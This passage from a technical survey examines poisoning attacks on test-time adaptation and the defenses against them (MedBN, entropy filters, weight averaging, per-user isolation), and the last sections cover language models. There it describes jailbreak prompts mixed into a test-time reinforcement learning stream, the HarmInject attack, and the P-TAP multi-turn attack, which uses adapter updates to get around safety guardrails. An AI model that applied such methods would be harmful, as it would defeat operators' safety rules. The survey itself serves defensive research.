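which keeps the median of the malicious activations close to that of the benign ones. The malicious images should then no longer stand out as outliers. Against TENT with MedBN on CIFAR-10-C, this attack succeeded 7.5% of the time, while the plain attack succeeded 18.4% of the time.

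Park and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness, but the penalty also reduced the attack's success against ordinary batch normalization, from 72.4% to 31.9%. The new attack was therefore worse, and an attacker would have no reason to use it. The penalty discourages shifting the malicious activations to one side, which is the most direct way to move a median.

In another test, an attacker who knew only the original weights succeeded 53.7% of the time against TENT with ordinary statistics and 11.2% of the time with MedBN.

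### Gradient masking

A less obvious weakness of the plain attack is that it relies on gradients, and the median provides almost none. If a channel has an 8-by-8 grid and the batch has 200 images, there are 12,800 activations, and only the middle one determines the median. A tiny change to any other activation doesn't change the median, so the median's derivative with respect to that activation is zero.

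For ordinary batch normalization, the derivative of the victim's normalized activation $\hat z_t$ with respect to a malicious activation $z_j$ contained the factor $1+\hat z_t\hat z_j$. The same calculation for MedBN, with $z_j$ not itself the median, gives

$$\frac{\partial\hat z_t}{\partial z_j}=-\frac{1}{N\rho}\,\hat z_t\hat z_j .$$

The 1 that came from the mean has disappeared from the gradient, leaving only the contribution of the scale. An attacker who follows this gradient learns how to stretch or shrink the scale but not how to move the median. The median can still rise if enough malicious activations cross from below it to above it.

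Gradient masking occurs when a defense makes the attacker's search fail without removing the harmful inputs it was meant to find. Attackers usually get around this by searching on a similar model with useful gradients, then using the inputs they find against the defended model.

Rifat and colleagues attacked models that used MedBN with malicious images they had optimized on a model with ordinary batch normalization. Images that raise the mean tend to push many activations upward, so they also raise the median. With 40 malicious images in a batch of 200 on CIFAR-10-C, the Feature Collapse Attack still raised error rates substantially for all five adaptation methods. Rifat and colleagues call MedBN largely ineffective and say it only makes malicious images harder to generate.

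*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* reports a similar result for the trigger-based attack. The attacker rehearses on the original model, which has ordinary batch normalization, and does not need to know that the server uses MedBN. The attack succeeded about 80% of the time, but in Nguyen and Nguyen's main experiments the attacker supplied half of each batch. If the MedBN test used the same mixture, the theorem does not cover it, because the theorem requires the malicious values to be in the minority. In that case, the result shows that MedBN can fail when an attacker supplies half of each batch, but it provides little evidence about an attacker who supplies 10% or 20%.

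The test by Rifat and colleagues is the better evidence because its malicious share was 20%, the same as in Park and colleagues' experiments on that dataset. It still isn't a direct comparison, because it used a different attack and a different network and measured only general damage. None of the three studies repeated the targeted Distribution Invading Attack on MedBN with images optimized on ordinary batch normalization, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 83.9% to 19.2% is real protection.

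Some of Park and colleagues' results suggest gradient masking. In their indiscriminate attack on ImageNet-C, the attacker knew the model's weights, the correct labels and the defense. It supplied a tenth of the batch and could change those images' pixels without limit, but the error rate rose by only 0.2 points. Harmful images probably exist and the search failed to find them. The results for the MAD are even weaker evidence of robustness, because there the scale also has almost no gradient.

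But masking can't be the whole explanation, because a malicious minority can't move the median far, whatever search method it uses. The median shift in the table above is much smaller than the shift the same images can cause in a mean. A fairer test would use the true median to compute predictions but replace its derivative with that of the mean when computing gradients. The attacker would then have a useful search direction at every step and would also see how the defended model responds.

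### Small shifts in many channels

MedBN treats each channel separately, which creates another weakness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that the median and the MAD resist outliers in one dimension, but that robust estimates made one coordinate at a time can miss shifts in oblique directions, which combine many coordinates. A shift of 0.07 standard deviations is trivial in one channel, but if an attacker who controls 5% of the batch achieves it in 1,024 independent channels at once, the center of the data moves by about 2.1 standard deviations in total. The next layer adds up contributions from all of these channels.

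Park and colleagues extended their theorem to several dimensions for both the channel-by-channel median and the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the data. The theorem again guarantees only that the shift is finite. They didn't use the geometric median because finding it requires an optimization in every normalization layer.

Another approach, from robust statistics, uses the covariance between coordinates. If a few malicious points have moved the mean in some direction, the variance in that direction will usually be abnormally large. An algorithm can find that direction, remove the points that lie furthest along it, and repeat until no such direction remains. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that for Gaussian data these algorithms run in polynomial time and can certify the final estimate under the assumptions of the model. Applying them to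 TTA would be harder because activations in a neural network aren't Gaussian, the deepest layers may have more channels than the batch has images, and the server would need to run the algorithm in many layers before it could answer.

A more recent defense changes the predictions rather than the normalization statistics. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) introduces SAFER, which makes several randomly altered copies of each image, with some blurring or filtering in each to weaken fine perturbations. It compares the features of the copies and the original, drops the version that agrees least with the rest, and averages the remaining predictions. The adaptation method then learns from this average. Koziak and Guo report that SAFER made several adaptation methods more resistant to malicious images prepared on a surrogate model.

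SAFER's predictions still depend on the batch. It standardizes every feature with the batch's mean and standard deviation, then scores each type of copy by averaging agreement over all the images. Malicious images can therefore influence which copies count toward the predictions for other images, through the same two statistics that MedBN and blending are meant to protect.

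## Defenses that filter inputs or restrain weight updates

Robust statistics protect the predictions for the current batch, but a gradient step on malicious images can still lower accuracy on later batches. An operator can defend against this by refusing to train on suspicious images or by limiting how much the weights can change. Researchers designed most of these measures to keep adaptation stable on noisy data, without considering attackers.

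### How EATA, SAR and SoTTA choose their training images

These three methods predict a label for every image in the batch, then train only on the images that pass a test. EATA and SAR test the entropy of the prediction. If $H(x)$ is that entropy and $H_0$ a threshold, the basic filtered loss is

$$L_{\text{filter}}(B)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\left[H(x_i)<H_0\right]H(x_i),$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the image passes and 0 if it doesn't. SoTTA instead requires the most probable class to have a high enough probability. With two classes the tests are equivalent. Both rely on the pattern that Wang and colleagues found with TENT, in which confident predictions are more often right.

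As further safeguards, EATA reduces the influence of images from classes it has predicted often and penalizes changes to weights that mattered for the original task. The penalty is $\lambda\sum_j F_j(\phi_j-\phi_{0,j})^2$, where $\phi_{0,j}$ is the original value of weight $j$ and $F_j$, its Fisher information, estimates how strongly the predictions depend on that weight. ETA is EATA without this penalty.

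SAR and SoTTA add sharpness-aware learning. Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current weights, while sharpness-aware training lowers the highest loss within a small distance $\rho$ of them:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \max_{\|e\|\le\rho}\ L(\phi+e).$$

The method approximates the inner maximum with one gradient ascent step, $e=\rho\,\nabla L/\|\nabla L\|$. It then computes the gradient at $\phi+e$ and applies it to $\phi$. This favors flat regions of the loss, where a badly directed update does little harm, but it requires a second gradient computation for every batch.

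### An excluded image still affects the batch

A filter judges an image by its prediction, and by then the image has already contributed to the batch's mean and variance, as the earlier attack on ETA showed. The results of Park and colleagues for targeted attacks on a single batch show how little the filter then matters:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT (no filter) | 72.4% | 79.3% | 91.5% |
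| ETA | 75.1% | 80.0% | 94.5% |
| SoTTA | 21.5% | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Running average of the statistics, no filter | 18.2% | 8.7% | 11.0% |

The attack succeeded slightly more often against ETA than against TENT. SoTTA resisted it far better, but Park and colleagues attribute this to SoTTA's moving average of the normalization statistics. The last row supports their explanation, since the moving average gives about the same protection without any filter.

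Rifat and colleagues found no such advantage. Under their Feature Collapse Attack, SoTTA had an error rate of 38.4% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 38.0% for TENT. Under the older Distribution Invading Attack, with correct labels, the rates were 34.4% for SoTTA and 33.6% for TENT. The reason may be that the version of SoTTA they attacked probably normalized with the current batch alone, since their test of blended statistics shows SoTTA's ordinary result at zero weight on the training statistics.

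An operator could keep rejected images out of the statistics by running the network twice, first to screen the batch and then to recompute the mean and variance from the images that passed. This would roughly double the computation for each prediction. The first pass would also still use contaminated statistics to decide which images to reject, and statistics taken only from easy images would fit difficult ones less well.

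When every batch contained malicious images, filtering by entropy did little to protect the weights either. Under the indiscriminate attack on CIFAR-10-C, Park and colleagues measured an error rate of 35.3% for EATA, about the same as for TENT and TeBN. The error rate was lower for SAR (31.3%) and SoTTA (26.1%).

### Why malicious images pass an entropy filter

The malicious images that Park and colleagues generated clustered at low entropy. On CIFAR-10-C, they made up 20% of each batch before filtering and at least 15% of the images that passed the ETA and SoTTA filters. A malicious image was therefore at least about 70% as likely to pass as a benign one.

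Rifat and colleagues found that malicious and benign images had similar entropy distributions, and that most malicious images had low entropy. In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, the malicious images had lower entropy than the benign ones. Lowering the entropy threshold would therefore reject more benign images before it rejected the malicious ones.

Nguyen and Nguyen say the entropy is low because their attack minimizes uncertainty to make sure of the target label. But their attack loss measures predictions for the images that carry the trigger and doesn't directly reward confident predictions for the malicious images. The confidence is more likely a side effect, because an image that shifts the batch statistics needs extreme activations in the deeper layers, and these often produce extreme scores for one class. If so, malicious images can pass the filter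 even when attackers don't design them to.

Gradient size doesn't separate malicious images from benign ones either. Rifat and colleagues found similar gradient norms for both, with many malicious images among the smallest. Park and colleagues also found small gradients for their malicious images. They conclude that sharpness-aware learning offers little protection, because it is meant to limit harm from large and noisy gradients.

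That conclusion applies best to attacks on shared statistics, which don't need large gradients. The evidence on lasting damage is mixed. Su and colleagues' low-entropy attack did much less damage to SAR than to EATA on CIFAR-10-C, but their high-entropy attack on CIFAR-100-C did more damage to SAR (56.1% error) than to EATA (37.9%). The two methods differ in more than sharpness-aware learning, so neither result isolates its effect.

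### Adding defenses one at a time

Su and colleagues provide the most direct test of measures that protect the weights. They began with plain entropy minimization on CIFAR-10-C and added defenses in turn, using the same two attacks and the same conditions as before. These are the error rates on benign images:

| Defenses | Balanced low-entropy attack | High-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.8% | 43.8% |
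| Entropy minimization alone | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| With an entropy threshold | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| With a threshold and augmentation | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| With a threshold, augmentation and averaged weights | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| All of these and random restoration | 20.4% | 20.3% |

Without an attack, TENT's error rate was 19.7%, so the three measures together removed nearly all the damage. But Su and colleagues don't report the error rate of each combination without an attack, so the table doesn't show how much the defenses reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking.

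The threshold admitted only images with an entropy below $0.05\log K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. With ten classes this is 0.115, which requires a probability of about 98% for the leading class. A threshold this strict also limits the influence of the images that pass. If all the remaining probability belongs to one other class, the entropy gradient at the threshold is about 0.09, two fifths of its maximum. The same limit applies to benign images, so the model learns more slowly from them too.

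An entropy threshold works well against uncertain inputs, and it halved the error rate under the high-entropy attack. The low-entropy attack makes the model confidently wrong, so many of its images pass the filter. With the threshold as the only defense, the model would still have performed slightly better without adaptation.

### How augmentation corrects some mistakes and spreads others

Augmentation brought the largest improvement in the low-entropy column, from 46.2% to 24.0%. Su and colleagues used CoTTA's augmentations, which randomly alter each incoming image, and trained the model to make consistent predictions for the original and its altered copies.

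An attacker might perturb a photograph of a dog so that the model assigns a 95% probability to "cat". The perturbation is optimized for particular pixels, so a random crop or blur partly destroys it. If the model classifies most of the cropped or blurred copies as dogs, training for consistency moves its prediction for the original image back toward the correct label, whereas plain entropy minimization would move it further toward "cat".

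Augmentation works as a defense only if altering an input removes the model's mistake on it. It helps against finely tuned perturbations, but it can spread a mistake that survives the alteration, as Hoang and colleagues found with the R.I.P. attack, which uses unmodified photographs.

Each altered copy also requires another pass through the network, and this added computation matters for a service that has to answer within milliseconds.

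### Averaged weights

The averaging here applies to the model's weights, unlike the running average of normalization statistics described earlier. The server keeps two versions of the model. Gradient steps change the online version, $\theta_t$, and a second version follows it slowly:

$$\bar\theta_t=0.999\,\bar\theta_{t-1}+0.001\,\theta_t.$$

The averaged model makes the predictions and supplies the labels that the online model learns from. An attack that shifts the online weights for one batch moves the averaged weights by a thousandth of that shift. If the attacker can keep the online weights at the shifted position, the averaged weights move about 10% of the way there in 100 batches and half of the way in about 700.

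Averaging the weights slows useful changes as much as malicious ones. One pass through the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C at a single severity takes 750 batches of 200 images. If the online model reached a new position at the start of that pass, the averaged weights would be only halfway there by the end. On a short stream, nearly all the benefit of adaptation would therefore have to come from the batch statistics. Keeping a second copy of the weights also doubles the memory needed for them.

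In the ablation, averaging lowered the error rate by 3.8 points under the low-entropy attack and 0.3 under the high-entropy attack. These figures probably understate its effect, because it was added last of these three measures, when little damage remained to prevent. CoTTA combines augmentation, averaging and restoration without an entropy filter, and its error rate stayed at 18.1% or below under both attacks. The filter may therefore be unnecessary once the other measures are in place.

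Weight averaging protects less against a longer attack. ROID and RMT also average weights, but after R.I.P. filled 500 consecutive batches, both were less accurate on CIFAR-100-C than a model that never adapted.

### Random restoration

With restoration, the server resets each weight to its original value with a probability of 1% after every update. A malicious batch's change to any one weight therefore has an even chance of surviving about 69 updates.

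Suppose every update pushes a weight by the same amount $s$. Its expected distance $d$ from the original value follows

$$d_t=0.99\,(d_{t-1}+s),$$

and levels off at $99s$ instead of growing without limit. Unlike a periodic reset, restoration never discards everything at once. But it also limits honest learning, and an attacker who can make $s$ larger raises the ceiling in proportion.

Su and colleagues also tested restoration on its own and measured error rates of 29.7% under the low-entropy attack and 50.7% under the high-entropy attack. Their table doesn't mark this test as using entropy minimization, but it must have included some updates, since restoring weights that never change would leave the error rate at 43.8%. If the updates were the same as in the undefended test, restoration reduced the error rate by about 24 percentage points under each attack. Adding restoration to the other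 three measures raised both error rates slightly.

Restoration takes very little computation, so an operator who lacks the computing power for augmentation might still find it useful. But under the high-entropy attack, a model using restoration was less accurate than one that never adapted.

### A simple change that weakened CoTTA's protection

Nguyen and Nguyen tested these measures with the trigger-based attack, in which the attacker shares a batch with the victim. Against CoTTA, they report success rates of 13.6% with stripes and 13.0% with a patch, far below the rates against TENT. When they applied ordinary augmentations such as blurring, cropping and flipping to the malicious images, the rates rose to 41.4% and 41.6%. Without an attack, CoTTA gave triggered images the target label about 3% of the time.

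Nguyen and Nguyen attribute the initial protection to averaged weights. They say augmentation gives the malicious images consistent gradients, which build up in the average instead of canceling out. But the attack works mainly through shared normalization statistics, so slowing the weight updates should hardly weaken it.

CoTTA's own augmentation is a more likely cause. Blurring and cropping incoming images damages perturbations that the attacker tuned to exact pixels. If this is the cause, malicious images that still work after such changes should recover much of their effect, and they did. Testing CoTTA once without augmentation and once without averaging would settle the question.

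The 13% figure overstated CoTTA's robustness, and the 41% figure may too. The attacker supplied half of the batch, which is a large share, but hadn't optimized the images against CoTTA.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defense

These defenses, like MedBN, need to be tested against attacks designed to get around them. An operator usually can't keep a defense secret for long, because the methods are public and an attacker can try several versions of an attack and keep the one that works. For example, an attacker who knows that TENT is using an entropy threshold can send inputs that the model gets wrong with high confidence. A test that used only the high-entropy attack would miss this and make TENT with the threshold seem safer than a fixed model.

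Random augmentation needs a particular kind of test. An attacker who computes a gradient for one random alteration learns how to defeat that alteration, while the server will draw another. The standard answer, called expectation over transformation, is to average the gradient over many draws:

$$g=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\nabla_{\delta}\,L_{\text{attack}}\left(T_m(x+\delta)\right),$$

where $T_1,\dots,T_M$ are random alterations and $\delta$ is the perturbation. An image optimized this way works against most alterations the server is likely to choose. The attacker pays for it with about $M$ times as much computation.

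Koziak and Guo first tested SAFER, the defense that averages predictions over altered copies of each image, against malicious images prepared on a surrogate model. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, TENT's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 27.8% when every image was malicious, but was 79.8% with SAFER. A stronger set of standard attacks on the surrogate made essentially no difference. But when the attacker took gradients through the random alterations, SAFER's protection collapsed. Koziak and Guo therefore limit their claim to attackers who prepare images on a surrogate without accounting for the defense.

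The experiments on SAFER provide little evidence about harm to other users, because their accuracy figures include the malicious images, which the attacker optimized to be misclassified. With half of the images malicious, TENT's accuracy was 53.1%. Accuracy would be about the same if benign images kept their usual 85% or so and malicious ones fell to about 21%, without the malicious images affecting predictions on benign ones. SAFER raised accuracy to 80.8%, but JPEG compression alone reached 80.1%. Both defenses may mainly repair the malicious images.

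SAFER's standard version processes five versions of each image, so the network does about five times as much computation. Three versions give most of the benefit. Without an attack, SAFER usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points on PACS, but by more elsewhere. On OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects in several visual styles, it lowered TENT's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 73.4% to 68.6%.

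### Detecting malicious images

Instead of measuring entropy, a server could compare each image's features with those of the rest of the batch, because the Distribution Invading Attack's malicious images are outliers in the deeper layers. But Su and colleagues' attack already uses a penalty to keep malicious features close to ordinary ones, so such a detector is a doubtful long-term solution. Nguyen and Nguyen list feature-based detection among the checks they have not tested.

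Disagreement between an image and its altered copies is another possible signal. Koziak and Guo use it in a variant called SAFER-A, which measures for each image

$$s=1-\cos\left(z_0,\ \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}z_v\right),$$

where $z_0$ contains the features of the original image and $z_1,\dots,z_V$ those of its copies. The higher the score, the less weight the original prediction receives. On the paintings in PACS, SAFER-A kept more accuracy than standard SAFER without an attack (82.6% against 80.1%) but much less when every image was malicious (48.4% against 71.7%). Part of this loss comes from the design, since even an image with a high score keeps at least a quarter of the weight on its original prediction. As a way to recognize malicious images, the signal remains largely unproven.

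Nguyen and Nguyen measured, over the whole benign group, how much an attack changes the rate at which predictions for an image and its altered copy disagree. On CIFAR-10-C with stripes, averaged over five adaptation methods, the full attack changed this rate by 20.2, apparently in percentage points. Using the attack loss alone, without the stealth loss, changed it by 20.1. Simply adding the stealth loss reduced the change to 5.8 but made the attack much weaker. The full attack is therefore no better hidden by this measure than one that ignores stealth, and an operator can count such disagreements without correct labels.

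Turning the measurement into an alarm would be harder. Nguyen and Nguyen compared each attacked run with an unattacked run on the same images, but an operator has no unattacked run for comparison. Snow or a dirty lens could also make predictions less consistent and cause a false alarm. An alarm for the whole batch wouldn't identify the malicious images, though the operator could respond by temporarily returning to the fixed training statistics.

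### Limits on each user

Every attack described so far weakens as the attacker's share of the inputs falls, so an operator can defend the model by limiting that share. Su and colleagues assume that repeated queries from one user could easily trigger alerts.

If a server accepted at most one image per account in each batch of 200, an attacker would need 40 accounts to control 20% of a batch. This limit would make most of the CIFAR-10-C attacks inconvenient. It would give less protection to a network like the one in Wu and colleagues' ImageNet-C experiments, where 5 malicious images in a batch were usually enough for a targeted attack. Five accounts are easy to create unless the operator verifies identities or charges for access.

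The limit should apply to each batch as well as to total traffic. Nguyen and Nguyen varied the attacker's share randomly between 10% and 50% from batch to batch, and the trigger attack succeeded about 60% of the time on average. When most shares were close to 10%, it still succeeded about 38% of the time. Nguyen and Nguyen don't explain why these averages are higher than their results for fixed shares would suggest. Occasional batches with a large malicious share may account for much of the success.

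Daily limits would be more useful against attacks that build up over many submissions. R.I.P. needed 32,000 submissions. At 100 images per account per day, an attacker would need 320 accounts to finish in one day, or 320 days with one account, during which other users' images would far outnumber the attacker's. The operator could also skip weight updates on images it has already seen, although small changes to the pixels would defeat an exact comparison. These limits do not slow adaptation much for ordinary users, but a customer who legitimately needs to send thousands of images would need an exemption, which an attacker could try to obtain.

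### Separate models for separate users

A server can isolate customers by computing normalization statistics from each customer's images alone and keeping each customer's weight updates separate. Malicious images can then affect only the account that sent them. Isolation doesn't depend on recognizing malicious images, so knowing about it doesn't help an attacker craft better ones.

Storing separate adapted weights for each customer can take little memory. TENT changes less than 1% of the weights, and customers can share the rest. For a network with 25 million weights, each customer would need fewer than 250,000 stored numbers, or about one megabyte. A method that updates every weight would need about 100 megabytes per customer, and twice that if it also kept an averaged copy. The server could still process different customers' images together in the convolutional layers, as long as it normalized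 each customer's images separately.

The amount of data per customer is the more serious constraint. A customer who sends hundreds of similar images at a time would lose little, because most of the gain from adaptation comes from recomputing the statistics on a batch. A customer who sends one photograph a week would have statistics from only a single image and would gain almost nothing from weight updates. For such customers, the operator could rely mostly on the training statistics, as MEMO does, and accept lower accuracy under severe corruption.

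Isolation also has to continue after adaptation. In federated learning, each participant trains a local copy of a model and a central server combines the updates, so one participant's changes can reach the others. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) describes a poisoning attack on federated systems that personalize models during use. It notes that lightweight TTA methods suit this personalization, but that learning online without labels also changes how an attacker can interfere. An operator who periodically merged customers' adapted weights to give new customers a better starting point would similarly let one customer's changes reach others.

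## Attacks on models without batch normalization and on other adaptive systems

### Normalization within one input

Transformers, the networks behind language models and many recent image models, usually have layer normalization instead of batch normalization. A transformer splits an image into patches, or a text into word fragments, and represents each piece by a list of $D$ activations. For piece $p$ of input $n$, layer normalization computes

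$$\mu_{np}=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d} z_{npd},\qquad \sigma_{np}^2=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d}\left(z_{npd}-\mu_{np}\right)^2 .$$

Neither sum runs over $n$, so no other input affects the result. Group normalization, an option for convolutional networks, averages over a group of channels and all grid positions, again within a single image. With either method, changing a malicious image does not affect the victim's normalized activations. Attacks through shared statistics therefore fail, and the operator does not need MedBN or blending.

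The weights are still exposed. Let $g_v$ be the gradient of the victim's classification loss and $g_m$ the gradient that a malicious input contributes to the adaptation loss. After one small step with learning rate $\alpha$, the malicious input has changed the victim's loss by about

$$\Delta\ell \approx -\alpha\,\langle g_v,\ g_m\rangle .$$

The attacker wants the inner product to be negative, as in Perry's attack on test-time training (TTT). One step has little effect if $\alpha$ is small, so the attacker usually needs many steps. If the server predicts before it updates, as TENT does by default, malicious inputs can't affect the predictions for their own batch.

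The Distribution Invading Attack needs a change to work on models without batch normalization. Its fast version assumes that the weights stay fixed while the server adapts, but in these models the malicious images can affect the victim only through the weight update. The attacker's gradient is therefore zero under this assumption, and Wu and colleagues note that the attacker must simulate the update instead.

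Operators can't get the same protection by freezing the statistics of a batch-normalized network and continuing to update its scales and shifts. When Wu and colleagues tried this without an attack, accuracy fell by about 15% to 50% for every adaptation method on all three benchmarks.

### A test with group normalization

In the conference version of their paper, Wu and colleagues added an experiment on TTT, using a residual network with group normalization. They didn't optimize any images. They turned some of the 200 images in each trial upside down and inserted them at random positions, which gives TTT's rotation task the wrong answers. These are the error rates on the benign images:

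| Rotated images out of 200 | No attack | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5% | 18.8% |
| 20 | 14.5% | 21.0% |
| 40 | 14.5% | 25.4% |

(The text gives the dataset as CIFAR-10-C and the table's caption as ImageNet-C. An error rate of 14.5% fits the former.)

With 40 malicious images, the error rate rose by 10.9 points, compared with 17.3 for the optimized attack on TeBN. That is a large increase for an attack that requires no computation or knowledge of the weights. It also shows that Perry's result didn't depend on sending malicious images consecutively.

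The result doesn't apply directly to TENT on a transformer, because TENT changes far fewer weights than TTT and was much harder to damage in Cong and colleagues' tests. Adaptation methods for vision transformers exist, but Wu and colleagues attacked only convolutional networks, so their figures don't show how much an attack would damage a vision transformer.

Test-time prompt tuning adapts a vision-language model, which matches images with written descriptions, by adjusting a few learned vectors that the model takes as input along with the class names. The standard form tunes these vectors on altered copies of one image and discards them before the next, so it is one of the single-image methods that Wu and colleagues consider free of this risk. A version that kept the vectors from one user's image to the next would allow attacks through weight updates, but Wu and colleagues did not test one.

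### Federated personalization

*FedPoisonTTP* studies federated learning in which the participating devices (clients) keep their images to themselves and adapt the model during use. In each round, a central server sends out the global weights $\theta^t$. Client $i$ adapts them to its own unlabeled images and returns the change $\Delta\theta_i^t$, and the server averages the changes:

$$\theta^{t+1}=\theta^t+\eta\sum_i \frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}\,\Delta\theta_i^t ,$$

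where $n_i$ is the number of images client $i$ used and $\eta$ is a scaling factor. The clients never share a batch. A malicious client can reach the honest ones only through this average, even though the networks in the experiments have batch normalization.

The attacker controls one or more clients and sees the global model in every round, but not the other clients' images or updates. To predict the next global model, they average the changes between recent global models, subtract an estimate of their own past contribution, and add the update they plan to send. When the real model arrives, they correct the predicted model by training it to match the real model's outputs on clean images.

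The attacker uses this predicted model to craft the malicious images, mainly with the high-entropy and balanced low-entropy losses of Su and colleagues and a similar feature penalty. The malicious client then adapts to a mixture of these images and clean ones, and returns an update no larger than an ordinary one.

A client that controls its own training could also falsify the update without altering any images. Crafting images makes more sense if the attacker can feed images to a device but can't tamper with its software.

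The threat model describes a single malicious client, but the main experiments use five out of ten, with half of each malicious client's images altered. A quarter of all images were therefore malicious. The table gives accuracy for the honest clients at severity 5, with ordinary averaging (FedAvg) and with no averaging between clients:

| Dataset | Method | Averaged, no attack | Averaged, attacked | Separate, no attack | Separate, attacked |
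|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | TENT | 81.2% | 78.0% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-10-C | CoTTA | 81.6% | 74.8% | 81.8% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-100-C | TENT | 68.1% | 55.2% | 68.6% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C | CoTTA | 65.9% | 50.7% | 66.2% | 61.7% |

On CIFAR-100-C, the honest clients lost 13 points of accuracy with TENT and 15 with CoTTA. CoTTA fell below the unadapted model's accuracy of 53.2% on the same clients' images. Three other ways of combining updates, including two designed to personalize the result for each client, gave nearly the same figures.

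The last column shows that honest clients using CoTTA lost 4.5 points on CIFAR-100-C even without averaging, when a malicious client has no way to affect them. This loss may partly come from comparing different groups of clients, since even the unadapted model scored one point lower in the attacked run. The rest is unexplained, so it would be safer to attribute only about 11 points of CoTTA's 15-point loss to the attack.

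CoTTA resisted Su and colleagues' attacks when it ran on a central server, but it did worse than TENT in the federated setting. *FedPoisonTTP* attributes this to the larger number of weights that CoTTA updates, all of which enter the average. A method's resistance on one server does not reliably predict its resistance in a federation.

The table also suggests an easy defense, which is to turn off the averaging. Without an attack, clients that shared updates were no more accurate than clients that adapted separately, so turning it off would not have lowered their accuracy and would have prevented most of the damage from the attack. These clients each adapted in batches of 100 images, and a client with very few images might need the others' updates more.

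Inputs that the model was uncertain about caused most of the harm, as in Su and colleagues' tests on TENT. With TENT and averaging on CIFAR-100-C, the high-entropy loss alone lowered the honest clients' accuracy to 58.3%, and adding the feature penalty lowered it to 55.2%. TePA's simpler entropy loss lowered it to 56.9%, while the balanced low-entropy loss had little effect (66.8%). On CIFAR-10-C, the feature penalty slightly weakened the high-entropy attack. Full access to the model's weights and the benign images made the strongest attack only about half a point more effective on either dataset.

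The attack appeared stronger with small batches. On CIFAR-100-C, average accuracy on benign images, including those of the malicious clients, was 63.5% with batches of 200 and 47.0% with batches of 10. The paper attributes this to large batches diluting the malicious images, but these made up half of a malicious client's batch at every size. Small batches also make normalization statistics noisier, and they raised the number of averaging rounds from 75 to 1,500. Separating these effects from the attack's would require a run with small batches and no attack.

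### Language models that learn from a mixed stream

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) updates a language model on the questions it receives. The model generates many answers to each question, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label. Answers that match it get a reward of 1, and all others get 0. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely, even if they are wrong, just as training on wrong pseudo-labels reinforces an image classifier's errors.

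Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, mixed jailbreak prompts into a stream of competition mathematics questions. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it should refuse. One set of weights learned from the whole stream, so the mathematics questions can stand for other users' inputs. The attacker needs no access to the weights, and the prompts came from existing collections, one of them tuned against Llama-3-8B. Jailbreaks made up 37.5% of the stream. The table gives accuracy on the unaltered mathematics questions:

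| Model | Before TTRL | TTRL, no attack | With JailbreakV-28k | With WildJailbreak | With prompts tuned against Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion weights | 8.0% | 14.8% | 10.7% | 13.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 24.0% | 37.7% | 35.0% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 6.2% | 10.8% | 6.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 22.0% | 31.5% | 18.1% | 20.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 6.5% | 14.0% | 9.0% | 6.2% | 0.0% |

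Accuracy fell in every case, by 1.5 to 14 points. In 8 of the 15 attacked runs, the model ended up less accurate than if it had never adapted, though sometimes by a negligible margin. The Qwen models always kept some of the accuracy they had gained from adapting.

Khattar and colleagues lengthened the attacked runs from 250 to 350 steps so that the model would see as many mathematics questions as before. When these questions make up 62.5% of the stream, 350 steps contain only about as many of them as 219 unmixed steps, so a small part of the loss may come from less practice. Less practice can't explain why a model falls below its starting point.

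The jailbreaks rarely made the models more dangerous. On held-out jailbreak prompts, the rate of harmful answers fell in 13 of the 15 combinations and rose in one. Most models already refused most of these prompts. TTRL takes its vote from the end of each answer. Refusals tend to end in the same few words, while harmful answers vary more and split the vote, so refusals easily win a majority and earn the reward.

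The same process also harmed the models' performance in mathematics. Khattar and colleagues found in the training logs that the models reused stock phrases for unrelated questions. The smallest Llama model often generated the claim that a problem was a classic one with the answer 0.

Harmless prompts can also cause this damage. When Khattar and colleagues replaced the jailbreaks with ordinary instructions, three models again lost accuracy in mathematics, and this time they also became more willing to answer jailbreaks. A shared model trained this way could therefore deteriorate just because its users ask for different things.

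A deliberate attacker can increase harmful answers and reduce mathematical accuracy further by putting a jailbreak and a mathematics question into the same prompt, an attack called HarmInject. Simple filters did not solve the problem. These experiments used small models and one mathematics benchmark, and the attacker supplied more than a third of the stream, so they are weak evidence about a large service where one customer sends a tiny fraction of the traffic.

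### Language models that adapt within one conversation

Other language-model attacks involve no sharing between users. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) covers methods that adapt the weights for a single prompt and reset them after the answer. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, the weight changes are stored in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that starts at zero and that the service deletes when the conversation ends. The attacker tries to get a harmful answer for themselves, which undermines the operator's safety rules.

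The P-TAP attack sends eleven queries that move gradually from a harmless request toward a harmful one. After each answer, the service trains the adapter to better predict the query's text. The twelfth query makes the harmful request. With these updates, the attack succeeded 72% of the time on Qwen3-8B and 31% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 59% and 15% for the same queries without updates.

The service's rule for weighting queries is almost the reverse of EATA's filter. If $s_t$ is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the words of query $t$, the query's weight in the loss is

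$$w_t=\lambda\,e^{\,s_t-\tau}\quad\text{if } s_t>\tau,\text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

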